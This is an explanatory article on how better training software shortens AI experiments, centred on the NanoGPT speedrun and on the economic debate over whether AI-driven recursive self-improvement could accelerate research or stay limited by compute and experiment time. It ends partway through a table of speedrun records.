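# Making AI experiments faster through software: the NanoGPT speedrun and the pace of AI research

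## What determines how long an AI experiment takes

An AI researcher has an idea for a better model, writes the code, trains a model with the change, and compares the result with a model that lacks it. One such round is a research cycle. Training takes minutes for a toy model and can take months for the largest ones, and for many questions the researcher learns the answer only when training ends.

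AI systems now do part of the thinking and coding, often much faster than people. How much that speeds up research as a whole depends on how long researchers still have to wait for training runs to finish. More chips can shorten the runs, and so can better software. The NanoGPT speedrun is a good public record of what better software can do. In this contest, volunteers train a small language model to a set quality on eight chips as fast as they can. METR (2026), a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, counts 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, a period in which the training time fell from about 45 minutes to under 2.

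### Training, loss and steps

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The speedrun's starting model has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens.

Training adjusts a model's weights in steps. In each step, the software takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next token, and calculates the direction in which a small change to each weight would have improved the predictions. Together, these directions form the gradient. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights. In autumn 2025, each step of the speedrun covered 262,144 tokens, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), an account by one of the record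 holders.

The loss measures a model's quality, and lower is better. It is calculated on held-out text, which is not used in training. For each token in that text, the model gives some probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. The speedrun's target loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 0.038, for the correct token, which is about as good as guessing evenly among 27 tokens.

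### From steps to minutes

Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and the end of a run, whatever the number of chips at work. Two identities break it down:

wall-clock time = number of steps × time per step

time per step = FLOPs per step / (number of chips × peak rate × utilization)

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The peak rate is the number of FLOPs a chip could perform per second if it never paused, and utilization is the share of that peak that the run achieves. Utilization stays below 100% because chips spend part of their time fetching numbers from memory, exchanging results with each other or waiting for data.

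Take a run with invented round numbers: 3,000 steps of 3.2 × 10^14 FLOPs each, on eight chips with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOPs per second and a utilization of 40%. The eight chips together perform 8 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^15 FLOPs per second, so a step takes a tenth of a second and the run takes 300 seconds. At a rent of $3 per chip-hour it costs $2. Here is what happens to time, compute and cost when one number changes and the others stay put:

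| Change | Wall-clock time | Compute (FLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 9.6 × 10^17 | $2.00 |
| 16 chips instead of 8 | 2.5 minutes | 9.6 × 10^17 | $2.00 |
| 1,500 steps instead of 3,000 | 2.5 minutes | 4.8 × 10^17 | $1.00 |
| Utilization of 50% instead of 40% | 4 minutes | 9.6 × 10^17 | $1.60 |

At best, adding chips shortens an experiment without changing the amount of arithmetic or the cost. Utilization tends to drop as chips are added, because a larger group has more results to exchange. Running fewer steps reduces the arithmetic, the time and the cost. Raising utilization saves time and money without changing the amount of arithmetic.

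In real training code, the factors affect one another. One contestant removed a layer from the speedrun's model, which made each step faster but the model slightly worse, and then added steps to partly compensate. The record fell from 2.731 to 2.717 minutes, even though the new run took more steps.

Gains in cost and speed can differ greatly, though people often quote a gain in cost as if it were a gain in speed. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a widely read blog, quotes figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on GPT-2, a language model that the company OpenAI trained in 2019. OpenAI used 32 chips for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy could reach a higher score on the same set of tests with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips in 3.04 hours, for about $73. Karpathy correctly calls this a 600-fold reduction in cost, but training time fell only 55-fold.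 Cost fell further because training took about 220 times fewer chip-hours and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3. Some of the gain comes from better chips, so none of these ratios measures software alone.

### The serial bottleneck

Adding chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Chips can share the work within a step, mostly by splitting the batch among them, so a larger batch allows more chips to be used at once. Larger batches also make the gradient less noisy because they average over more samples, as speedrun contributor varunneal notes. But beyond the critical batch size, adding more data to each step does little to reduce the number of steps needed.

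A serial bottleneck is a part of the work that must wait for an earlier part, and adding workers or thinking faster will not shorten it. A research cycle has one because the researcher cannot interpret a result until the run has produced it, and often cannot choose the next experiment until they have interpreted the previous one.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl set out the arithmetic of such cases in 1967, and it takes three lines to derive. Suppose that a task takes time T, and that a fraction p of this time goes to a part that somebody makes s times faster. The rest, (1 − p)T, stays as it was. Then:

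new time = (1 − p)T + pT/s

speedup = T / new time = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without bound, p/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). This limit, known as Amdahl's law, means that the unimproved part of the work determines the maximum overall speedup.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, five for thinking and coding and five for running the experiment. If an AI system made the thinking and coding ten times faster, that part would take half a day and the whole cycle 5.5 days, a speedup of about 1.8. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the experiment would still take five days, so the cycle would only be twice as fast.

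The run takes up 91% of the 5.5-day cycle, so the next gain has to come from shortening the run. Halving it would save 2.5 days, five times as much as eliminating the thinking time. If software made the run ten times faster, the whole cycle would take one day.

Amdahl's law also applies within a training run. If an operation takes up a tenth of every step, speeding it up can save at most a tenth of the training time.

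The law assumes a fixed task with its parts in a fixed order, but researchers have some freedom to change both. They can start several experiments at once and think about one while another runs. METR saw this when it set AI agents (models that edit code, launch experiments and read the results by themselves) to work on the speedrun. With a single eight-GPU machine, the agents spent a lot of time waiting. After METR gave them four machines and tools for launching runs in parallel, they used up their thinking budget about twice as fast. METR calls the observation anecdotal, and it concerns runs of under two minutes. This overlap helps when an agent has several independent ideas to test, but not when each experiment depends on the last.

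Researchers may also use a speedup to run larger experiments. If a run becomes twice as fast and the laboratory then trains a model that needs twice the compute, the experiment takes as long as before, though the researchers learn more from it.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In May 2024 Karpathy published a recipe for training the smallest version of GPT-2 with llm.c, a compact training program he had written. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that training on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, takes an hour and a half on eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. The equivalent time on eight H100s, the next generation of the same chip, is 45 minutes.

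The speedrun fixes the hardware because faster chips can halve the time without any new idea about training. Every run uses eight H100s, so the number of chips and their physical capacity are the same, and differences in time come from software: how many steps the recipe needs, how many FLOPs each step takes and how well the code uses the chips. The peak rate also depends partly on software, since an H100 does arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer digits and contestants may choose the number format. The target has to stay fixed too, because anyone can finish sooner by stopping at a worse model.

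The machine-learning researcher Keller Jordan turned Karpathy's run into a contest, with the run's final loss of 3.28 as the target. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as reaching that loss or lower on FineWeb's validation text in the least time, using eight H100s. The name comes from NanoGPT, an earlier program on which the code is based.

Contestants may change almost everything, including the model's architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the low-level code, but not the stream of training and validation tokens. In January 2025, when the record was 2.992 minutes, one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes by using a token vocabulary nearly half the size, but the entry did not count. Loss is an average per token, so changing the tokens can change what a loss of 3.28 means. Contestants may choose how much text the model processes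 at once during validation. The formal target is a probability of at least e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760) for the first 10,485,760 validation tokens, and any valid way of computing that probability is allowed.

The speedrun's official times include training but not preparation. Before the first training step, a compiler translates the code into kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, and the machine runs them a few times on dummy data to warm up. Compiling adds around 7 minutes the first time someone runs the code, about three times the 2-minute-20-second record of October 2025. A researcher has to wait for this too, so the official times understate how long a single experiment takes.

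Jordan tightened these rules after the 21st record. Until then, the first ten training steps were not timed, and contestants could use a compiler setting that took about 25 minutes to tune kernels and saved about 3 seconds of training. Under the new rules, the 21st record's time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes with no change to the method.

Two runs of the same code end at slightly different losses, partly because the weights start from random values. Someone could run a program many times and report only a lucky run that fell below the 3.28 target. A new record therefore needs enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the mean loss meets the target. If the true mean were above 3.28, results this good would occur less than 1% of the time.

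The organizers waive the test for changes that affect only how fast the code runs, since those shouldn't change the loss. This waiver has failed once. A contestant's later tests showed that records 23 and 24, and very likely 22 and 25, had a mean loss of 3.281, just above the target. Jordan found that the cause was probably a change he had made to how the code rounded some numbers, and he let the records stand. The excess was tiny, but so were the gains in question, with record 23 beating the previous record by less than a second. Record 26 brought the loss back under the target.

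Differences between machines cause errors of the same size. Two computers with eight H100s each run at slightly different speeds, so contestants first rerun the old record on their own machine, then subtract their measured gain from the official time. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds. A contestant's rerun took 86.74 seconds, and the improved code took 86.22 seconds on the same machine. Subtracting the gain of 0.52 seconds from the official time gave a new record of 85.58 seconds. Each entry therefore includes the measurement errors of the ones before it. These errors hardly matter compared with the fall from 45 minutes, but they make the order of two entries half a second apart unreliable.

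The contest has grown to three tracks. The main track, which people usually mean by "the speedrun", times the training of a small model. The medium track works the same way but uses a larger model, which METR notes began at 350 million parameters, and a target loss of 2.92. Its starting run took 5.8 hours.

The optimizer track is not timed. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the winner is whoever reaches the target in the fewest steps, and contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules (how settings such as the step size change during the run), the initial weights and some other numerical settings. *Leaderboard*, a results board for AI agents working on this track, lists starting points of 3,500 steps with Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun, and 5,625 with the more common AdamW. It accepts a single run as proof only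 if the loss falls below 3.275, a margin that guards against lucky runs. Because only steps count, an optimizer that needs 10% fewer steps would win on this track even if it made each step 20% slower, although it would then lose on the main track.

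## The argument that faster experiments shorten the whole research cycle

If thinking and coding take little time, researchers spend most of the research cycle waiting for experiments. Some researchers still expect AI research to accelerate a great deal, because the length of an experiment depends partly on software, and AI systems write software. An AI system that improves the training code shortens the next experiment. Researchers, human or artificial, then complete more cycles in a month, and some of those cycles lead to further improvements to the code. Others produce a more capable AI system, which finds improvements faster.

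In the NanoGPT speedrun, one training run took 45 minutes in May 2024. With the code of April 2026, a contestant could do more than twenty runs in that time, not counting compilation. If even a few of the extra runs lead to another speedup, the number of runs per hour rises again.

Forethought, a research organization, studies an extreme form of this loop that it calls a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems keep improving AI algorithms, faster and faster, without new hardware. Forethought defines software progress as anything that gets the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so the term covers much more than training code.

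### A cycle that shortens itself

Take a research cycle of ten days, and suppose that every cycle yields an improvement that makes the next one 10% shorter. The second cycle takes 9 days and the third 8.1. The time needed for n cycles is:

10 + 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9² + … + 10 × 0.9^(n−1) = 100 × (1 − 0.9^n) days

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the total approaches 100 days without reaching it. An unlimited number of cycles therefore fits in 100 days. The 51st cycle takes about 74 minutes, and the 101st, including the idea and the coding, takes 23 seconds, less time than a single speedrun.

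Now suppose that two of the ten days cannot be shortened and only the other eight shrink by 10% per cycle. The time for n cycles becomes 2n + 80 × (1 − 0.9^n) days.

| Cycles completed | Days needed without a floor | Days needed with a two-day floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1 | 72.1 |
| 20 | 87.8 | 110.3 |
| 50 | 99.5 | 179.6 |
| 100 | 99.997 | 280.0 |

With the floor, researchers finish 16 cycles in the first 100 days, compared with ten if nothing improved. The pace later levels off at one cycle every two days, which is five times the starting pace. A floor therefore allows a large speedup but prevents an explosion. Early on, an observer would have trouble telling whether there was a floor, because the first ten cycles take only a week longer with it than without it.

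The loop can also fail without reaching a floor. The fiftieth cycle has to yield the same 10% saving as the first, although researchers usually find the easy savings early. If the saving were 10% after the first cycle, 5% after the second, 3.3% after the third and so on, only 12 cycles would fit in 100 days. AI systems also have to be able to find the savings, since people could not supply a new one every few minutes. And savings found in small experiments have to work on large models too, or the loop will speed up small experiments without producing better AI.

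### Davidson's analysis of retraining

The time it takes to train the AI system itself could limit how short the research cycle gets. A better training recipe does little for a model that already exists, so someone has to train a new one, which in early 2025 took about three months for the most capable models. Tom Davidson concludes in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), which he labels a rough research note, that retraining would slow the acceleration without preventing it.

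His simpler calculation starts from how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. His best guess is about five, but it could be as low as two or higher than ten. He assumes that AI systems already do all the research, and uses a standard growth model in which research effort produces progress but later gains take more effort.

Davidson then adds retraining as a separate step after the software is improved. To double the pace of the whole process, developers now have to halve the duration of both steps. The five software doublings halve the time it takes to improve the software, and developers use a sixth to halve the retraining time. Normally they would use a twofold gain in training efficiency to get a more capable model from the same compute. Here they train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. The pace therefore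 doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining always adds one software doubling, so it causes the largest proportional delay in the most extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double after ten software doublings, retraining delays that by 10%. If it would otherwise double after one, retraining makes it take twice as long.

Some of Davidson's assumptions exaggerate the delay. He treats the two steps as consecutive, although developers keep improving the software while a model trains. But his estimate of a 20% delay from retraining also assumes that developers can keep halving the training time, and whether they can remains an open question. Ten halvings would turn a 90-day run into one of about two hours. Davidson notes that this requires the work of training to be divided well enough among chips, and that retraining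 could otherwise slow progress much more.

Davidson also built two spreadsheet models, which give much longer delays. In both, a developer has just trained an AI system that can do all AI research, using 10^29 FLOPs over 100 days. Algorithmic efficiency at first doubles roughly every month, about ten times the pace of early 2025. In the model without retraining, all the compute goes into finding better algorithms, and each discovery immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the model with retraining, half the compute goes into finding better algorithms and half into training the AI system further.

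Progress in the model with retraining is slow at first, because a few weeks of extra training add little to the 100 days already spent. Davidson measures progress in effective training FLOPs, which give each FLOP more weight as algorithms improve. The total rises from 10^29 at the start to 1.6 × 10^29 after 60 days, 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days and 1.3 × 10^30 after 200 days, and after that each gain speeds up the next. Davidson describes a hundredfold increase by day 200, but these figures amount to a thirteenfold one.

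Both models end when capabilities go to infinity. Davidson uses this as a marker and expects real systems to reach some limit sooner. The table gives the number of months until then:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, initial run of 100 days | With retraining, initial run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
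| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The bottom row also starts from faster progress, with efficiency doubling every half month. Retraining makes the process take roughly three times as long if the initial run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30.

These delays differ from the earlier 20% because the two estimates make different assumptions about what happens before AI takes over the research. In the simple calculation, software progress speeds up gradually and developers shorten their training runs along the way, so the runs are already short by the time progress is ten times faster. In the spreadsheets, AI takes over suddenly while training still takes months. On Davidson's account, then, software that shortens training today would also shorten the later acceleration, since a developer that starts with 30-day runs gets through it much faster than one that starts with 100-day runs,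 which he thinks is unlikely to finish within ten months.

The spreadsheets assume that developers can keep training the existing model. This assumption favors the loop. Davidson set out to examine the practice of training each new model from scratch, which would discard the compute already spent and so lengthen the delay.

Some improvements need no new training run. Developers can give a model better instructions or tools, or run it more cheaply by storing its weights with fewer digits. Davidson leaves these improvements out of his retraining model, but thinks they could allow a very fast acceleration if they turned out to be large.

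### Getting more out of the same chips

Retraining happens once per model, but researchers run many experiments between one model and the next, and these take compute too. A sceptic can say that because AI research depends on experiments, a fixed number of chips will limit a laboratory's progress however many AI researchers it has. Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which is also a rough note.

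His central reply is that research needs compute only to run experiments. When a laboratory's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, with models as capable as before. The supply of experiments therefore grows along with the supply of AI researchers.

However, running more experiments is different from running shorter ones. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 ten-day experiments at once, and an improvement halves the compute each one needs. It can then run 200 experiments in ten days or, if the saving also shortens the runs, 100 in five days. Davidson's reply is mainly about running more experiments, but the strict form of the loop argument, in which each experiment builds on the last, depends on each experiment finishing sooner.

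Davidson considers a more specific version of the objection, that the experiments that matter may be those close in size to the largest training runs, such as ones that use 1% of a laboratory's compute. Better algorithms do not let a laboratory run more of these, because each uses a fixed share of its compute. He replies that researchers may not need them, since they might be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the compute. He also argues that over the preceding ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it did not.

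The historical argument is good against the claim that large experiments alone set the pace, but weaker as a forecast. Total compute grew enormously in those ten years, so researchers could run many more small and medium-sized experiments, whereas in a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays fixed.

Experiments can also become more informative. Davidson expects abundant AI researchers to come up with better ideas, design better tests, optimize every part of the code and stop runs early wherever possible. A team that abandons a hopeless ten-day run after two days saves eight days of waiting. This works only if the first part of a run predicts how the rest will go.

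Finally, Davidson argues that a shortage of compute stops the acceleration only if it blocks every route to progress. Researchers might still make progress by extrapolating from small experiments, designing better experiments, or building better tools around existing models.

Although he advocates the argument, he gives only a 10–40% chance to its extreme form, in which effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. His best guess is that compute would not hold back the early stages but could well do so after a few tenfold gains.

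### Claims that the loop has begun

In 2026 AI companies began to say they could see the start of such a loop in their own work. In June Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They use the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor, and write that Anthropic is "not there yet". But they claim that AI already speeds up the company's research, and that even if Claude never learns to choose research problems well, a conservative reading of the evidence implies "compounding acceleration".

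Experiment speed is central to their reasoning. They say most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Large-scale progress then depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine "how fast you can run experiments, how many you can run at once".

Their evidence on the length of experiments is thinner. They quote an employee who says that models now implement, test and evaluate ideas roughly ten times faster than before, but that figure includes coding and analysis as well as the run itself. They also report a test in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about threefold to 52-fold in a year, but they warn readers not to take this for a real-world training speedup. They don't report how much Anthropic's own training runs have shortened. Their case for compounding rests largely on each researcher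 directing far more work than before, which could raise the company's output even if every run took as long as before.

Favaro and Clark also acknowledge the limit that Amdahl's law sets. Anthropic's engineers now merge so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Favaro and Clark expect that if AI systems build their own successors, the pace will depend entirely on available compute, or on how fast those systems discover more efficient algorithms.

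Anthropic's chief executive made a stronger claim in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He says that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI has also reported "early signs" of it. Both statements are about AI development as a whole, so the faster progress could be partly due to shorter experiments, but also to faster coding or more people and agents at work.

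In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Anthropic will start with 14 days. If every generation of models had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six. Software could still shorten the experiments within each generation.

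## The argument that experiments will go on limiting the pace

Sceptics accept that software can shorten an experiment, but doubt that this will make AI research as a whole keep accelerating. They argue that extra thinking cannot make up for a shortage of experiments. They also argue that laboratories use the time they save to run larger experiments, so researchers wait as long as before.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

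Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to describe how well one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate it for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They combine research compute K and cognitive labor L into a single quantity, effective research effort:

F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

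The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much compute matters. If σ is below 1, compute and labor are complements, so with compute fixed, research effort approaches a ceiling no matter how much labor a laboratory adds. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and adding labor alone can raise effort without limit. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Effort then has no ceiling, but it grows more slowly than labor.

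The table shows what the formula gives when compute stays fixed, the two inputs have equal weight, and effort starts at 1:

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate of θ × A^φ × F^λ, where θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the losses when many researchers work in parallel. Once an AI system can replace a human researcher, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of that system, so L grows along with A while K stays fixed.

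If σ is below 1, the extra copies soon stop helping, and progress explodes only if φ is above 1. Discoveries would then make further discoveries so much easier that human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which they consider possible, though the evidence is mixed.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

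Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between chips and people. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost buys more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If the relative price of compute halved, a company with a σ of 2.58 would use six times as much compute per employee and spend three times as much on compute for every dollar of wages. With a σ of 0.5, it would use only 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and compute would take a smaller share of its budget.

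In the baseline version, only total research compute matters, and a laboratory may divide it into experiments of any size. This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labor look like good substitutes.

In the frontier-size version, experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu replace K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

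E = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x allows for extrapolation from smaller experiments. It is 1,000 if an experiment with a thousandth of the compute of a full training run is informative enough. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor achieves nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

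The estimates differ because chips became much cheaper relative to wages, while models grew so fast that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on chips as they got cheaper, as one would expect if compute can replace labor. But if companies spend a growing share on experiments even as these get more expensive, they probably cannot replace them easily.

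The benefit of better algorithms also depends on which version is used. Davidson answered the compute objection by arguing that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. In the formula, K then grows in step with L. Doubling both inputs doubles F whatever the value of σ, so an explosion again requires only that φ + λ exceed 1. In the frontier-size version, better algorithms leave E unchanged, because they raise what a laboratory gets from research compute and from training compute in the same proportion. Researchers could still escape the limit by learning to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, which would raise x.

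Experiments may have to be large, partly because some algorithms bring bigger gains at larger scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a compute bottleneck.

The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu note that if only total compute mattered, taking training compute into account should not change the estimate, but it changes it completely. This counts against the baseline. So does one of their checks, in which calculating compute prices another way lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 but within about one standard error of it. The frontier-size estimate stayed near or below zero in the checks on the sample and on prices.

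But the frontier-size estimate rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimates, but keeping it constant does, because the number of near-frontier experiments then never changes in the data. Once the calculation accounts for training compute, prices can explain only differences in the number of employees. An estimate of how well people replace experiments ought to use data in which the number of experiments varies.

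Whitfill and Wu have since worked on the same subject with a larger group of economists. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the 2025 findings "inconclusive". They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says experimental compute may be a strong complement to labor, but leaves it out of its model.

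### Evidence from other industries

Without a good estimate for AI research, one can start from industries that economists have measured. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, took this approach in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which appeared before the Whitfill and Wu paper. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. Epoch AI argues that with such a value, an acceleration based on software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

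Epoch AI also observes that, among the fields of software it examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far labor could replace them. Epoch AI adds that scientists have automated parts of their work for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and lately AI coding tools, without any explosion of progress. It concedes that all this evidence is of low quality.

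Davidson replies in his Forethought note that such estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. A laboratory full of AI researchers could change that ratio by several powers of ten, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. In the table above, raising σ from 0.7 to 2.58 less than doubles research effort with ten times the labor, but multiplies it by more than seventy with a thousand times the labor. A twofold change in the ratio would barely distinguish between these values of σ.

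He also objects that the data measure increases in the number of workers, while AI researchers may also become smarter and think faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times.

Finally, Davidson thinks the ceilings these estimates imply are too low. AI researchers could use unlimited thought to design smaller and better experiments, whereas a factory cannot do much with it. He thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible and that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

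The point about range is strong, but it also weakens the estimates that favor the loop. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 comes from companies staffed by people and has to be extrapolated just as far. Davidson's own range rests on his judgment and conversations with AI researchers, and its lower end still caps research effort at about 32 times the starting level.

Compute can also stop an explosion without imposing a ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute takes about two thirds of spending on AI research. If σ is 1, labor then has an exponent of one third, so doubling labor while compute stays fixed raises research effort by only 26%. Before allowing for fixed compute, the paper finds that doubling research effort might well more than double software efficiency, which would be enough for a runaway loop. Allowing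 for fixed compute divides all the central estimates by three, which puts them below the threshold for such a loop.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. They think such work is still a small share of research spending across the industry. But if that share keeps growing while the supply of chips stays fixed, less compute will be left for experiments.

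None of these formulas includes the time a single experiment takes to finish. Ho and Whitfill point out that, because of this wait, even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. A laboratory with plenty of compute and AI researchers would therefore still gain from making each experiment faster, as speedrunners do.

### Spending the saved time on larger experiments

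A laboratory can shorten an experiment and then use the time saved to train a larger model. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that much software work merely keeps up with such growth. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, calls this work "optimizations", by which he means fitting the training code to particular chips and a particular training setup. When a company buys more chips, the old code uses them less efficiently, and engineers have to adapt it.

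In Byrnes's example, a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak rate. It buys more chips, but they have trouble exchanging results fast enough, so utilization drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. An outsider sees a bigger model and the same utilization as before, although the engineers may have done brilliant work. Byrnes compares this to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run to stay in the same place.

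Here is what his example would mean for waiting times if the company started with a ten-day experiment on 1,000 chips and doubled the number of chips:

| Chips and code | Utilization | Same experiment | Experiment with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 60% | 10 days | 20 days |
| 2,000 chips, old code | 40% | 7.5 days | 15 days |
| 2,000 chips, improved code | 60% | 5 days | 10 days |

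If the company doubles the size of its experiments along with its chips, the run still takes ten days. The better code saves five days compared with running the larger experiment on the old code, but the research cycle is no shorter than before.

Historically, developers have used much of their progress in algorithms to build bigger models rather than to shorten training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two thirds a year.

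This habit limits the pace only if researchers need the larger experiments. The company in the table could repeat its old experiment and have the answer in five days. If researchers can learn what they need from small ones, a laboratory in a hurry can stop enlarging its experiments. But if useful experiments have to stay close to frontier size, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-size version, the laboratory has to keep enlarging them and will not get its answers sooner.

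In a software intelligence explosion, no new chips arrive, so engineers would not have to keep adapting their code to new ones. Their improvements would shorten experiments of a given size, but only up to a limit. Chip utilization cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 40% can make a run at most 2.5 times as fast. Storing numbers with fewer digits also helps, but each number takes up at least one bit. Byrnes guesses that optimization could make a hasty first version 20 times as efficient, and could still triple efficiency many months later. He does not believe it can keep producing a tenfold gain every two years.

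Better learning algorithms face no such hardware limit, because they reduce the amount of arithmetic a run needs. Byrnes thinks they have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate leaves out the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, and a correction to the balance between model size and data. At 30% a year, the compute needed for a fixed experiment halves every 2.6 years, which is far too slow for an explosion unless AI speeds up the progress.

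He applies the same reasoning to Karpathy's 600-fold reduction in the cost of matching GPT-2. He suggests it is plausible that sixfold came from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code optimizations and eightfold from better training data. He did not check these figures in detail. If they are roughly right, better algorithms and code together account for about a 12-fold reduction.

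### Questions of fact in dispute

The two sides disagree about the following:

1. How much can software save on a fixed experiment?
2. Does each further saving cost more effort?
3. Can AI systems find the savings with little human help?
4. Do savings found on small models work on large ones? Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a key crux. If the savings don't carry over, the frontier-size version is closer to the truth.
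5. Can developers shorten the largest runs?
6. Have faster experiments already quickened AI development?

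## NanoGPT speed-ups that cut the amount of training needed

The NanoGPT speedrun is one measure of how much software can speed up a fixed experiment. Between May 2024 and June 2026, the time to reach the target loss fell from 45 minutes to 77.5 seconds, a factor of 35.

The table gives twelve of the times. Those up to October 2025 come from the contest's list in *Modded-NanoGPT*, and the one for March 2026 comes from METR. The two for June come from *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), in which the AI company Recursive reports on a system that proposes and tests ideas by itself.

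| Date | Time (minutes:seconds) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45:00 | Karpathy's starting run |
| June 2024 | 31:24 | Tuned learning rate, rotary positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24:54 | Muon optimizer |
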